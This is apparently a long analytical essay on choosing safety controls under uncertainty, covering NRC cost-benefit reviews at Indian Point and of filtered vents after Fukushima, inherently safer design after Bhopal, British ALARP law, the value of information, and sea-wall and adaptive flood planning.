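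The state challenged two inputs to the computer program that estimates the consequences of an accident: the cost of decontaminating land and the time it would take. Lyman (2016), in *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC*, explains where Entergy's figures came from. Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticises NRC. Entergy had used default values from the early 1990s, adjusted for inflation, as had all other applicants for renewal. The state's team traced the cost figures to an unpublished report from 1984. Neither Entergy nor NRC's staff could find the report or provide any other evidence for the figures.

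New York argued that estimates based on available data were always higher than the defaults, and that Entergy should have considered the clean-up after Fukushima. Entergy and NRC's staff maintained that the defaults had a rational basis. Common values make it easier to compare plants, and they stop owners from choosing figures that suit them. But any error in them affects every plant, and a value that is reasonable for farmland may be far too low for the suburbs of New York.

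The licensing board sided with Entergy in 2013. According to Lyman, the board accepted that the original report was missing but reasoned that capable people had checked the figures at the time. The state appealed to the NRC's commissioners, who reversed the decision on these inputs on 4 May 2016. According to Westfair Online, they wrote in their order that the board's decision contained "obvious material factual errors".

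Reports of the ruling differ. Westfair Online reported that NRC had used the wrong data, but in Lyman's account, the commissioners objected that nobody had shown the data to be right. If his account is correct, the true cost of a clean-up could still have been close to the default.

The commissioners ordered further sensitivity analyses with other values for the cost and time of decontamination. In January 2017, during that work, the parties signed an agreement to close the plant early, and two months later the licensing board dismissed the remaining objections. Entergy then reported that the new analyses added no controls to those that already looked worth their cost.

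This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Entergy calculated the benefits over 11 years for one reactor and 10 years for the other. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, that reduces the value of every control by about 30 per cent compared with a 20-year renewal. The shorter period was right for deciding what to install in a plant that was about to close, but it was a poor test of whether the disputed inputs mattered, since some controls might have paid for themselves over 20 years.

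NRC's staff published their final review, with a summary of the sensitivity analyses, in the *Generic Environmental Impact Statement for License Renewal of Nuclear Plants* (2018). They wrote that the early closure affected only one of their conclusions, about contaminated groundwater. That suggests the shorter period made little difference, but doesn't prove it. For example, a conclusion that Entergy had no duty to install anything could stand even if several more controls had become worth their cost.

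A large change in the clean-up figures can also leave the list unchanged, because clean-up is only part of the cost of an accident. Suppose it makes up $40,000 of the $100,000 yearly risk in the earlier example. If clean-up becomes ten times as expensive, the total rises to $460,000, and the control that removes 30 per cent of the risk is worth about $1.5 million, still short of $2 million. The real increase may be smaller, since the authorities can condemn land that would cost more to clean than it is worth.

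### What happens to a control that passes

Even if the new analyses had found ten more controls worth their cost, Entergy would probably not have had to install any of them. Under NRC guidance, an owner has to install a control as part of a licence renewal only if it relates to managing the effects of ageing. Ageing management covers long-lived parts that work without moving, so it leaves out most new pumps, procedures and training. NRC staff expect the owner to consider acting on the other controls, but the owner decides whether to do so.

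Lyman criticises this arrangement, along with the low standard of proof. Before Indian Point, NRC had rejected challenges to these analyses as long as it considered the analyses "reasonable", even when opponents offered better data, and it had ruled that they didn't need peer review. NRC holds that its existing rules provide adequate protection, so the extra controls are optional. That is a coherent reason for not making owners install them, but it doesn't justify accepting weak analysis, because an owner who is free to choose still needs to know which controls are worth the money.

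Most plants also go through the analysis only once, because an owner who has done it for an earlier licence doesn't have to repeat it at the next renewal. The owner must still report any "new and significant information" that would affect the result. NRC (2013) acknowledged an "apparent ambiguity" in these rules when Limerick's owner applied for renewal. The rules exempted the owner from a new analysis, but the existing one dated from 1989 and covered only changes to the plant's design.

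Applicants for approval of a new reactor design have to do a similar analysis, mostly of hardware, since the procedures and training don't exist yet. The NRC expects few standard controls to be worth their cost for these designs, because the estimated risk is so low. There is little operating experience to check that estimate against, but changes are cheapest at this stage.

These rules come from guidance written before May 2025, when the president ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations, so some may have changed since.

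### Filtered vents after Fukushima

NRC can also order existing plants to add a control. If the control isn't necessary for adequate protection, NRC has to show that it would make the plants substantially safer and that the gain justifies the cost. After Fukushima, NRC's staff had to decide whether filters for radioactive gas met this test.

The filters were for boiling-water reactors with Mark I and Mark II *containments*, the structures meant to hold in radioactive material. In a severe accident, steam and gas build up inside the containment, and operators may have to let some out before the pressure breaks it. Operators at Fukushima had trouble doing this. In March 2012 NRC ordered US plants with these containments to install more reliable vents. But those vents didn't have to work after the core had melted, and they had no special filters.

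NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, a 2012 staff report, compared four options. The first was to do nothing more. The second was to install stronger vents that would still work during a severe accident, with a pool of water to trap some of the radioactive material. The third, which was more expensive, added an engineered filter to the stronger vents. The fourth was a "confinement strategy", which would require each owner to show that some combination of pools, sprays and filters would hold back enough of the material.

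The table gives the staff's estimates in millions of 2012 dollars, with future amounts discounted at 3 per cent. The low and high estimates use the 5th and 95th percentiles for radiation doses to the public and for damage outside the plant.

| Option | Cost | Benefit, low | Benefit, best estimate | Benefit, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger vents, Mark I | 72–95 | 0.09–0.11 | 18–22 | 66–83 |
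| Stronger vents, Mark II | 52–110 | 0.03–0.04 | 6.2–7.5 | 24–29 |
| Vents with filters, both types | 520–670 | 0.68–36 | 42–87 | 160–230 |
| Confinement strategy, both types | 180–260, plus costs nobody could estimate | 0.52–25 | 45–71 | 140–200 |

The staff were very uncertain about the benefits. Their high estimate of the benefits of stronger vents on Mark I containments is more than 700 times their low one. The filters still clearly failed the numerical test. Their benefits cover between 6 and 17 per cent of the cost on the best estimate, and less than half on the high estimate.

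The filters look no better compared with stronger vents than with doing nothing. They would cost roughly $400 million to $465 million more than stronger vents on both types of containment, and the best estimate of their extra benefits is only about $18 million to $58 million.

Most of the filters' estimated benefits came from avoiding damage to property, so doubling the value that the staff put on radiation doses would not come close to doubling the total. Analysts measure the total dose in *person-rem*, so 1,000 people who each receive one rem make 1,000 person-rem. NRC's *Severe Accident Risk Analysis* includes results for the filters at both $2,000 and $4,000 per person-rem. On the best estimate, the benefits would have to be at least six times as large for the filters to break even.

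The staff recommended the filters even though they admitted that the measurable benefits did not exceed the costs. They argued that the calculation was very sensitive to its assumptions and that other benefits justified the decision. The main one was *defence in depth*, the principle of having several independent barriers so that safety never depends on just one. Filters would also make emergency planning easier and reduce contamination of land that people had already left. The staff ranked the three active options under 11 headings and placed the filters highest on five, including defence in depth and uncertainty.

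Rankings can show that the filters have more unmeasured benefits than the other options, but not that those benefits were worth the $430 million to $630 million needed to justify the cost. Some of the headings also overlap. Independence of barriers, for example, is a large part of defence in depth. The report lists regulatory efficiency as a benefit of the filters in one part and as a drawback in another.

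A plant owner could reasonably object that no control will ever fail the test if staff can value unmeasured benefits as highly as they need to. But a barrier like this is most useful in the accidents that the model gets wrong, so a calculation that relies on the model will tend to undervalue it. Both points seem partly right. The staff could have made a stronger case by saying how likely they thought a large error was, which readers could then have disputed. For instance, if the staff believed there was a one in ten chance that the true risk was 100 times the best estimate, the expected benefit would be about 11 times as high, and the filters might well have been worth buying.

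The industry also told NRC that adding filters later might mean redesigning the vents that plants were already preparing to install. This is a reason to decide quickly, but it doesn't bear on whether to require filters. The staff had encouraged owners to allow for filters in their designs, much as NASA planned to prepare the Ares I second stage for hardware it might not need.

In March 2013 the commissioners required the stronger vents but not the filters, and told the staff to study filtering further as a possible new rule. The staff completed another analysis in 2015, and the commissioners ended the work that August without requiring filters.

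The commissioners seem to have relied partly on unmeasured benefits too. On the best estimate, the measured benefits of the stronger vents for Mark II containments were only 6 to 14 per cent of their cost, about as low as for the filters. The main difference was that the vents needed at most about $100 million in unmeasured benefits to break even, while the filters needed at least $430 million.

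## Minimal design impact as a criterion

One reason to prefer the control with the least design impact is that disruption is expensive. A cost-benefit analysis like the NRC's captures that expense. But a large change can also make years of test results irrelevant, and that loss has no obvious dollar value.

### Scoring design impact

The table compares two controls from the workshop under six headings. The details are invented.

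| Heading | Extraction fan | Sealed line |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost (or mass, in a vehicle) | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Changed interfaces | A hole in the wall and a power supply | Every machine that handles solvent |
| Lost performance | None | Each batch takes longer to load |
| Repeated testing | One airflow measurement | New tests of the product, and leak tests of the line |
| Delay | 1 week | 12 weeks |
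| New ways to fail | A clogged filter | An explosive mixture inside the line |

Several of these can be given a monetary value. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* that an owner may claim costs including installation, training, extra maintenance, and business lost in a shutdown needed only to fit the control.

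Other rules in the checklist stop owners from exaggerating the cost of a control. Owners have to subtract any savings and leave out "deluxe" versions of the control. They can't count postponed production as lost. For example, oil that stays in the ground while people work on a platform can be pumped later, so the main loss is interest. If the decision depends on lost production, the owner should show that doing the work during planned maintenance wouldn't change it.

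Residual risk already includes any new ways the system could fail because of a control, so the workshop owner shouldn't count them again as disruption. Otherwise, a control's quick installation could offset a possible explosion in the scoring. HSE gives the example of a fan that protects workers by blowing fumes outside, where the public breathes them. The harm to the public reduces the fan's benefit. If a control creates a different hazard, the employer has to deal with that hazard separately, and shouldn't use the control if the new risk would still be larger than the old one.

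The size of a design change does not reliably predict its effects. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz describes a plant copied from an earlier one, but with floors 10 feet apart instead of 8. The extra height stopped a fluid from circulating by convection, which made the plant less efficient. A team that scored only cost and delay would have rated this change as negligible.

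### The case for changing little

A small change preserves what people know about a system. If a pump has run for 20 years without trouble, that record is still good evidence after someone fits an alarm, but much weaker evidence after someone replaces the motor. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) accepts a version of this argument. Under its *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a company that builds several reactors to one design can generally use the last as a template for the next, without reopening settled safety arguments. The overall risk must be low, and the company must still take account of new experience and differences between sites.

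A small change is also usually easier to reverse. If the air turns out to be clean, the workshop owner can unscrew a fan and sell it, but she can't easily undo a sealed line that runs through every machine. Reversibility has practical value because HSE allows employers to relax controls when circumstances change, as long as the risk stays low enough.

The fan also wastes less money if the hazard proves small. If there is a 60 per cent chance that the workshop needs no control, the fan wastes $600 on average and the sealed line wastes $30,000. But if the vapour level is 50, the fan is too weak and she has to buy the sealed line anyway. Trying the fan first makes sense only if she will soon find out whether it is enough and the harm in the meantime is small.

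### The order of precedence

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks controls by how effective they generally are. The table shows this order, as reproduced by the defence procurement reference site AcqNotes, with examples from the workshop.

| Order | Kind of control | In the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard by choosing another design or material | Clean parts with water |
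| 2 | Change the design to make harm less likely or less severe | Use a solvent that evaporates less |
| 3 | Add engineered features or devices | Extraction fan |
| 4 | Add warning devices | Vapour alarm |
| 5 | Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Masks |

Engineers should move down the list only if the controls above are not feasible or not enough. For the most severe hazards, they should avoid relying on the last row alone. According to slides on the standard from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, no amount of training or protective equipment lets a team record a hazard as eliminated.

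Controls near the bottom of the order usually change the design less, so a team that minimises design impact will tend to start there instead of at the top. The standard doesn't entirely prevent this, because it lets engineers take cost, schedule and performance into account. A team that calls every redesign "not feasible" can follow the order and still end up relying on protective equipment such as masks. Safeguards added to a finished AI model also come mostly from the lower half of the order.

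### Inherently safer design

Kletz argued that engineers should try to remove hazards before adding equipment to control them. He set out the idea in a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak", according to the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). This approach is known as *inherently safer design*, and the chemical industry groups its methods under four headings:

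- Substitute: use a less hazardous material, such as water instead of a flammable solvent.
- Minimise: keep less of the hazardous material.
- Moderate: use it in a less dangerous form or under milder conditions, for example diluted or chilled.
- Simplify: remove unnecessary equipment and steps, which leaves fewer chances for error.

The December 1984 accident at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, shows why this matters. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid. Four systems should have limited the harm: refrigeration to slow the reaction, a scrubber to neutralise the vapour, a flare tower to burn it, and a water curtain to react with anything that escaped. According to the National Research Council, the refrigeration had been diverted to another part of the plant, the scrubber was inactive, and the flare tower was out of service for maintenance. The water curtain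 was corroded and too small for the release. More than 40 tons of MIC escaped, reportedly killing nearly 3,800 people immediately.

If four independent systems are each out of action one day in ten, all four will be out on only one day in 10,000. The systems at Bhopal weren't independent, because the same poor maintenance and management affected all of them. An analyst who multiplied their separate chances of failure would have badly underestimated the risk.

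MIC was an intermediate in making the plant's pesticides, and Kletz considered storing it convenient but not essential. A plant with 4 tons of MIC could not have released 40 tons, whether or not its scrubber worked. Many companies greatly reduced their stocks of hazardous intermediates after the accident, which suggests that they could have done so earlier.

This makes inherently safer design especially useful when the size of a hazard is uncertain. The benefit of a scrubber depends on estimates of how often it will work and how much vapour it can handle. A smaller stock limits the largest possible release even if those estimates are wrong.

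One disaster at a badly run plant doesn't show that added devices usually fail. Removing a hazard from one place can also move it to another. The National Research Council gives the example of a plant that installs a smaller tank and has to switch from rail deliveries to lorries. A rail car holds about ten times as much as a lorry, so the plant needs many more deliveries, and they travel by road, where a leak may be harder to deal with. This second objection is weaker for a chemical that a plant makes and uses on the same site.

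Sometimes a safer process doesn't exist yet. At Flixborough in England, where an explosion killed 28 people in 1974, the plant converted only 6 per cent of its hydrocarbon on each pass and had to recycle the rest, so it held a large amount of hot, flammable liquid. According to Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy*, one company began researching how to reduce the quantity but gave up when it realised that stage of nylon production already had excess capacity. NSPE, a US engineers' society, describes a newer process that works with gas and holds much less of the chemical.

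The first project to use a safer design bears most of the disruption. Around 1990, Kletz described a compact rotating device called Higee that could halve the capital cost of distillation equipment and would hold a smaller amount of hazardous material. It worked, but very few companies used it. Distillation was a small part of the cost of a whole project, so managers saw a small saving and a risk of delay. Kletz thought large companies should buy one or two and cover any losses centrally, because the whole company would gain from the experience. Scoring design impact one project at a time leaves out this benefit to the company.

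### When a hazard comes to light late

Changes cost more as a design matures, so if an owner discovers a hazard late, the best control may no longer be worth its cost.

Suppose a design change would prevent £300,000 of harm over a plant's 25-year life. It costs £100,000 while the plant is being designed, so the owner should make it. Once the plant is running, the same change costs £1 million because workers have to stop production and cut out pipes. If the owner discovers the hazard with only ten years of operation left, the change would prevent only £120,000 of harm. The cost is then more than eight times the benefit instead of a third of it, although the hazard and the control are the same.

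Refusing the change at that point may be the right decision. HSE accepts that an existing plant may have more residual risk than a new one, because of the cost of retrofitting, the danger of the installation work and the plant's shorter remaining life. But this means an owner who looks for hazards late has to do less about them. Owners can prevent this by looking while the design can still change, and again whenever a major renovation is due.

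Discovering a hazard late can also lead people to ask a narrower question. The immediate cause of the Challenger accident was a failed seal between two sections of a booster rocket. Engineers improved the seal, but Kletz asked whether the rocket's body had to be made in sections. Two decades later, the motor for Ares I was still made in sections, and NASA refused to change the number of sections to reduce the vibration.

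### Threshold, weighted criterion or tie-breaker

Suppose the owner of a plant that stores a toxic intermediate is considering three controls. The figures are invented, and the length of the shutdown represents overall design impact.

| Control | Share of the risk that remains | Shutdown | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm and training | 40% | 1 week | £50,000 |
| Scrubber | 10% | 4 weeks | £500,000 |
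| Make the chemical as needed and store none | 1% | 20 weeks | £3 million |

The owner wants little risk and little disruption, but the choice depends on how she uses the second criterion.

| Use of design impact | Rule | Control chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Reject any shutdown over 2 weeks, then take the lowest risk | Alarm and training |
| Weighted criterion | Score risk and shutdown from 0 to 1 and weight them equally | Scrubber |
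| Tie-breaker | Take the lowest risk, and use shutdown only to separate equals | No storage |

Using design impact as a threshold removes the two strongest controls before anyone considers how much risk they would prevent. This is reasonable if the limit is real, for example if a rocket can't lift the extra weight. If two weeks is only what the production manager would like, the owner has put a preference ahead of safety.

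With equal weights, the scrubber scores 0.81 and the other two controls score 0.50 each. The scrubber scores highest as long as risk has between about 17 and 78 per cent of the weight, so the owner doesn't need to set the weights precisely. But the scores depend on which options are on the list, as with any such scale.

The result of the tie-breaker depends on what counts as a tie. If the owner considers any control adequate that leaves no more than 10 per cent of the risk, the scrubber and no storage are tied, and she chooses the scrubber because it takes less time. But if the risk is five times what she thought, the scrubber leaves 50 per cent of the risk she originally estimated for the plant with no control, while no storage leaves 5 per cent. Two controls are tied only if both are adequate across the whole plausible range of the hazard.

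The tie-breaker has a different fault if the owner applies it strictly. She would have to spend £2.5 million more than the price of the scrubber even if the extra reduction in risk were tiny, so she needs some limit on what she spends on safety.

### Reasonable practicability in British law

British employers generally have to keep risks "as low as is reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The main case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith described weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner could refuse a measure only if the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

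Design impact therefore counts, since it involves money, time and trouble, but safety has more weight. HSE expresses this extra weight as a *disproportion factor*. An owner can reject a control if its cost divided by its benefit is greater than this factor. The factor ranges upwards from 1 and should be higher for greater risks. HSE has no formula for setting it, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. ONR treats the test as mainly qualitative, with calculations as support.

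HSE gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. In 2003 values, removing this risk for 25 years is worth £9,283. HSE says it is unlikely that the plant should have to spend more than 10 times this amount, so it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000.

The limit is inexact because, as HSE warns, some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. A £200,000 control would cost about 22 times the benefit, just over twice the limit. Unless the owner had already used cautious inputs, that wouldn't be convincing evidence that the control was unreasonable.

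Suppose removing all the risk from the stored chemical in the earlier example is worth £1 million. The alarm costs about 0.1 times its benefit, the scrubber 0.6 times, and ending storage 3 times. If the disproportion factor is 5, the owner can't reject any of them on cost, and HSE requires the control, or combination of controls, that leaves the least risk, so she has to stop storing the chemical even though the scrubber is much cheaper. If the factor is 2, she can choose the scrubber.

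The outcome can depend on the starting point of the comparison. HSE wants each option compared with the present situation. A new plant has no present situation, so the comparison starts from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as established good practice. If that option were a scrubber, and the costs were the same, going on to eliminate storage would cost an extra £2.5 million for a benefit of £90,000. The owner could refuse, because the extra cost would be about 28 times the benefit.

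The comparison with the scrubber seems a better test of whether the last £2.5 million is well spent, but it is only as reliable as the estimate of the hazard. If the risk were ten times as large, the ratio would fall from 28 to 2.8.

The test may soon change for nuclear sites. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a government taskforce proposed in November 2025 asking whether a measure is proportionate instead of whether it is grossly disproportionate. The firm notes that a judge had called the existing test an "unjustified gloss" on the law. In *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), the UK government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry and to complete any changes by the end of the year. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that only 10 of the taskforce's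 47 recommendations had made significant progress.

A lower factor would give design impact more influence. At a factor close to 1, the owner in the example could reject the option of storing nothing, unless the risk proved to be about three times her estimate.

### Building in room for a stronger control

An owner who doesn't want to install a strong control yet can prepare the design for it, as NASA planned to do with the second stage of Ares I. This may mean leaving an empty space, building a stronger foundation, or adding a spare pipe connection or extra electrical capacity.

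Let *k* be the cost of the preparation and *p* the chance that the owner will need the control later. Fitting it then costs *S* with the preparation and *R* without it. The preparation is worth its cost if

k < p(R − S)

Suppose preparing for a scrubber costs £30,000. Fitting one later would cost £400,000 with the preparation and £900,000 without it. Preparation saves money on average if the chance of needing the scrubber is more than 6 per cent.

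Installing the scrubber at once costs £350,000. Preparing and waiting costs £30,000 plus an average of *p* × £400,000, which is cheaper if *p* is below 80 per cent. The owner can therefore be very unsure about the hazard and still know that preparation is the best choice.

Waiting also leaves the plant less protected until the scrubber is in place. If the expected harm during the delay is £200,000 in the case where the scrubber proves necessary, waiting is better only when *p* is below about 53 per cent. And if the first sign of the hazard could be a disaster, as with the tank at Bhopal, the owner may never get to use the preparation.

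She should therefore write down in advance what evidence would lead her to install the scrubber, and who would decide. Someone also has to keep the reserved space free, or other equipment will probably fill it. The next planned shutdown is often a good time to install it, since HSE recognises that a control can be reasonable to fit then even if it wouldn't justify a shutdown by itself.

It is easier to leave room for a device than for a different process. The owner can leave an empty concrete pad for a scrubber, but can't cheaply prepare a plant to switch to a new chemical reaction. With storage, the owner can instead start with the cautious option by building a small tank and leaving space for a larger one, then expand only if experience shows that the hazard is small enough.

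## When to refine the estimate and when to choose

An owner who leaves space for a scrubber gains time to learn how large the hazard is. But a study of the hazard is worth paying for only if its result could change which control she chooses.

### The value of information

Suppose a factory stands beside a river, below an old embankment. If the embankment is sound, floods over the next ten years will do an average of $10 million of damage. If it is weak, the average is $200 million. Engineers put the chance that it is weak at 20 per cent. The owner can fit watertight doors for $5 million, which would halve the damage, or build a flood wall for $30 million, which would prevent 95 per cent of it.

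The table adds the price of each control to the damage that remains, in millions of dollars.

| Control | Embankment sound (80%) | Embankment weak (20%) | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 200 | 48 |
| Watertight doors | 10 | 105 | 29 |
| Flood wall | 30.5 | 40 | 32.4 |

The doors have the lowest expected cost. If the owner knew the embankment's condition before choosing, she would fit the doors for a sound embankment and build the wall for a weak one. Her expected cost would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40, or $16 million, so knowing the condition is worth $13 million to her.

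Analysts call this figure the *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI). If K(a, s) is the total cost of control *a* in state *s*, and E is the average over the states, then

EVPI = minₐ E[K(a, s)] − E[minₐ K(a, s)]

The first term is the cost of the best single choice, and the second is the average cost if she can choose after learning the state. The difference is the most any survey could be worth.

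Real surveys make mistakes. A survey that gives the right answer 90 per cent of the time, whatever the embankment's condition, is worth about $10 million. One that is right 55 per cent of the time provides some evidence but is worth nothing, because she would fit the doors whatever it found. A finding of weakness would raise the chance that the embankment is weak from 20 to about 23 per cent, but the wall has the lower expected cost only above about 24 per cent.

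Suppose instead that a second team of engineers persuades her that the chance is 25 per cent. She should now build the wall, but switching saves her less than $1 million on average, because the two controls cost nearly the same at that probability. Inspecting the embankment is worth far more than settling the argument about the probability.

Information is also worth less to someone who is already nearly sure. If the chance of weakness were 1 per cent, perfect information would be worth only $650,000.

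### Choosing by the worst case or by regret

If the owner assumes that the embankment is weak, she chooses the wall. She would also choose it to minimise her largest possible *regret*, which is how much worse the chosen option turns out than the best option in the state that occurs. Her largest regret would be $65 million with the doors and $20.5 million with the wall.

The wall costs only $3.4 million more on average, and it cuts the worst-case cost from $105 million to $40 million. Many owners would pay that extra amount, as people pay for insurance, especially if a $105 million loss would bankrupt the company.

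But neither rule uses the probability of a weak embankment. If it were 1 in 1,000, both rules would still select the wall, which would cost about $20 million more on average than the doors. An owner who follows either rule also has no use for a survey unless it could rule out a weak embankment completely.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose the damage occurs evenly over the ten years, the owner can install either control immediately, and a survey will reveal the embankment's condition for certain. If the embankment is weak, each year without the wall adds $19 million of damage. The chance that it is weak is 20 per cent, so waiting costs an average of $3.8 million a year.

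She could also fit the doors now and build the wall later if the survey finds a weakness. She would then have paid for doors she no longer needs, but they would have halved the damage in the meantime. The table shows the expected total cost in millions of dollars, excluding the price of the survey.

| Length of survey | Wait with no control | Fit doors now, decide on the wall later |
|---|---|---|
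| 1 year | 19.8 | 18.8 |
| 2 years | 23.6 | 20.6 |
| 4 years | 31.2 | 24.2 |

Fitting the doors and never doing a survey costs $29 million, so waiting for the survey with no control is worse if the survey takes more than about 3.4 years. Fitting the doors first is better than waiting if the survey takes longer than six months.

This works because the doors are cheap and don't make the wall harder to build. It would work less well if the first control made the second harder to install, as the nuclear industry said might happen if plants fitted new vents and the NRC later required filters.

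Waiting can also make a control unavailable. If the only firm that can build the wall will close next year, a two-year survey cannot help decide whether to build it.

### How high to build a sea wall

Flood walls can be almost any height, so the question is often how much protection to buy. In Stein and Stein (2013), in *How good do natural hazard assessments need to be?*, the economist Jerome Stein and his son Seth, an earth scientist, set out a simple model for this. Let *n* be the amount of protection, such as the height of a wall, and C(n) its cost. Let p(h) be the yearly probability of an event of size *h*, and L(h, n) the loss it would cause. The present value of the expected loss is

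Q(n) = D × Σ p(h) L(h, n)

where D converts a yearly loss into a sum of money today. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, D is about 20 over the long term. The best level of protection minimises the total cost, K(n) = C(n) + Q(n). At that level, one more metre of wall costs exactly as much as the damage it would prevent.

Suppose a wall costs $10 million per metre of height, and the expected damage without one has a present value of $200 million. Each extra metre reduces the remaining damage by the same proportion, so a wall n metres high leaves expected damage of Q(n) = 200e^(−n/5) million dollars. The best height, which minimizes the wall's cost plus the remaining damage, is 5 × ln(200/50), or about 6.9 metres. If the expected damage without a wall is really $800 million, the best height doubles to about 13.9 metres.

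The table shows the total cost in millions of dollars.

| Height of wall | If the hazard is low | If the hazard is high |
|---|---|---|
| No wall | 200 | 800 |
| 6.9 m | 119 | 269 |
| 11.5 m | 135 | 195 |
| 13.9 m | 151 | 189 |

If the two hazards are equally likely, the best height is 11.5 metres. This is closer to the higher of the two heights because a wall that is too low costs the town $81 million more than the best one, while a wall that is too high costs only $32 million more. Uncertainty therefore raises the best height in this example, but not all the way to the height for the worst case. With an 11.5-metre wall, the town would be within $16 million of the best result either way, so a better estimate is worth at most that much.

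Stein and Stein also recommend choosing an estimate between the high and low ones. They find it encouraging that an inaccurate estimate still leads to a better result than doing nothing, unless it greatly overstates the hazard. In the example, planners would have to overestimate the low hazard about 13-fold before their wall cost more than it was worth. But doing better than nothing is an easy test, which a 19-metre wall would pass despite wasting $75 million compared with the best height. The result also depends on losses being finite, which is harder to assume for some catastrophic risks.

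The Steins developed the model partly with Japan's Tohoku coast in mind. In March 2011, a tsunami much larger than expected from the hazard maps went over the coastal defences, killed more than 15,000 people and caused $210 billion in damage. *Finding a sensible balance for natural hazard mitigation with mathematical models* (2013) reports that the sea walls there had been 5 to 10 metres high and that Japan was rebuilding them to about 12 metres. Critics argued that moving people or improving evacuation would be better value, especially where the population was small and shrinking. Planners can't test that objection with a model that varies only the height of the wall. They would also have to calculate the total cost of evacuation and compare the two.

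The fuller version of the model adds a *risk premium*, a charge for how variable the losses are, which favours more protection. It also allows for two views of when large earthquakes happen. In one, a large earthquake is equally likely every year, no matter how long ago the last one was. In the other, an earthquake is less likely just after one has happened and becomes more likely as strain builds up.

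The choice between these views can matter more than the exact height. If residents could be sure that no large tsunami would come for 30 years, the value of D would fall from 20 to about 4.6, and the low hazard's expected damage from $200 million to about $46 million. If the hazard was low, the first metre of wall would cost more than the damage it prevented, so the town should build nothing yet. If the hazard was high, the best wall would be about 6.5 metres instead of 13.9.

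In *How much hazard mitigation is enough?* (2014), Seth Stein describes the curves as a guide to thinking, which can show that some strategies make more sense than others. He doesn't claim that planners can calculate a true optimum. He complains that communities often don't compare options at all. After hospitals collapsed in a 1971 earthquake, California required hospitals to strengthen their buildings but didn't consider the cost or how they would pay. More than 40 years later, most still didn't meet the standard, and meeting it would have cost at least $50 billion.

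### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The calculations so far needed a probability for each state. The table compares three methods that analysts use under deep uncertainty, when people can't agree on those probabilities.

| Method | Takes in | Computes | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust decision making | Possible strategies, a model, and a wide range of futures | How each strategy performs in every future | The conditions in which each strategy fails |
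| Info-gap analysis | A best estimate and a minimum acceptable result | How wrong the estimate can be before each option fails | The tolerance of each option for error |
| Adaptive pathways | Options, lead times, and the conditions in which each option stops being adequate | When each option will reach its limit in different futures | A sequence of options, with signals for when to switch |

Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed *robust decision making*. Suppose the factory owner won't give any probability for the embankment's condition but wants to keep her total cost below $60 million. Analysts try 15 futures, combining damage of $10, $50, $100, $150 or $200 million with doors that prevent 30, 50 or 70 per cent of it.

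The doors miss the target in six of the 15 futures. They always miss it when the damage is $200 million and never when it is $50 million or less. Between those levels, the result depends on how well they work. The wall meets the target in all 15, provided it prevents 95 per cent of the damage. The owner now knows to find out whether damage could exceed about $80 million, the level at which the doors begin to miss the target if they work badly. She can also look for a better strategy, such as starting with the doors and adding the wall if an inspection finds a leak, and test it in the same futures.

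Real studies may test thousands of futures and use a computer to search for the conditions that make a strategy fail. People can use the results even if they disagree about which futures are likely. The doors missed the target in six of the 15 futures, but that proportion isn't a probability, because it depends on which futures the analysts chose to test. If they had also tried damage of $20, $30 and $40 million, the doors would have missed the target in six of 24 futures, and the proportion would have fallen from 40 to 25 per cent without any new information about the river. Every future also comes from the same model, so the method gives little protection against a mistake in the model.

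The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap analysis*, which starts from a best estimate and considers values progressively further from it. Suppose the owner wants a control that costs at most $15 million more than the best available. If *H* is the damage without a control, in millions of dollars, the doors cost 5 + 0.5H and the wall costs 30 + 0.05H. The doors are acceptable if *H* is at most about 89, and the wall is acceptable if *H* is at least about 22.

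If her best estimate is 48, the doors are more robust, because the estimate can be off by 41 before they fail but by only 26 before the wall does. If her best estimate is 70, the wall is more robust, because the estimate can be off by 48 before it fails but by only 19 before the doors do.

The main objection to info-gap analysis is that its answer depends on the starting estimate, even though people turn to the method because they don't trust their estimates. In the original example, 48 was the average damage, and the true figure was either 10 or 200. An owner who starts from 48 and stops when both controls have failed never considers 200, the case where the choice matters most. The method suits an engineer who has a fairly good estimate and wants to know how much error a design can tolerate. When the estimate is little better than a guess, the owner should at least repeat the analysis from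 several starting points and see whether the ranking changes.

### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Planners who use *adaptive pathways* choose a first step and work out what would make them take the next, rather than committing to one control permanently. Suppose the sea can rise 30 centimetres before a town's defences become too low, and raising them takes 15 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the town has 60 years and should start work in 45. If it rises 10 millimetres a year, the town should start in 15 years. The town doesn't need to know today which rate is right, but it has to measure sea level and be ready to act by the earlier date.

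The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes London's plan of the same name as the first UK strategy to make recommendations about tidal floods for a range of possible climate futures. Planners can raise the defences earlier if sea levels rise faster than expected, or wait if the rise is slower. If the projections increase greatly, planners can switch to a different set of controls.

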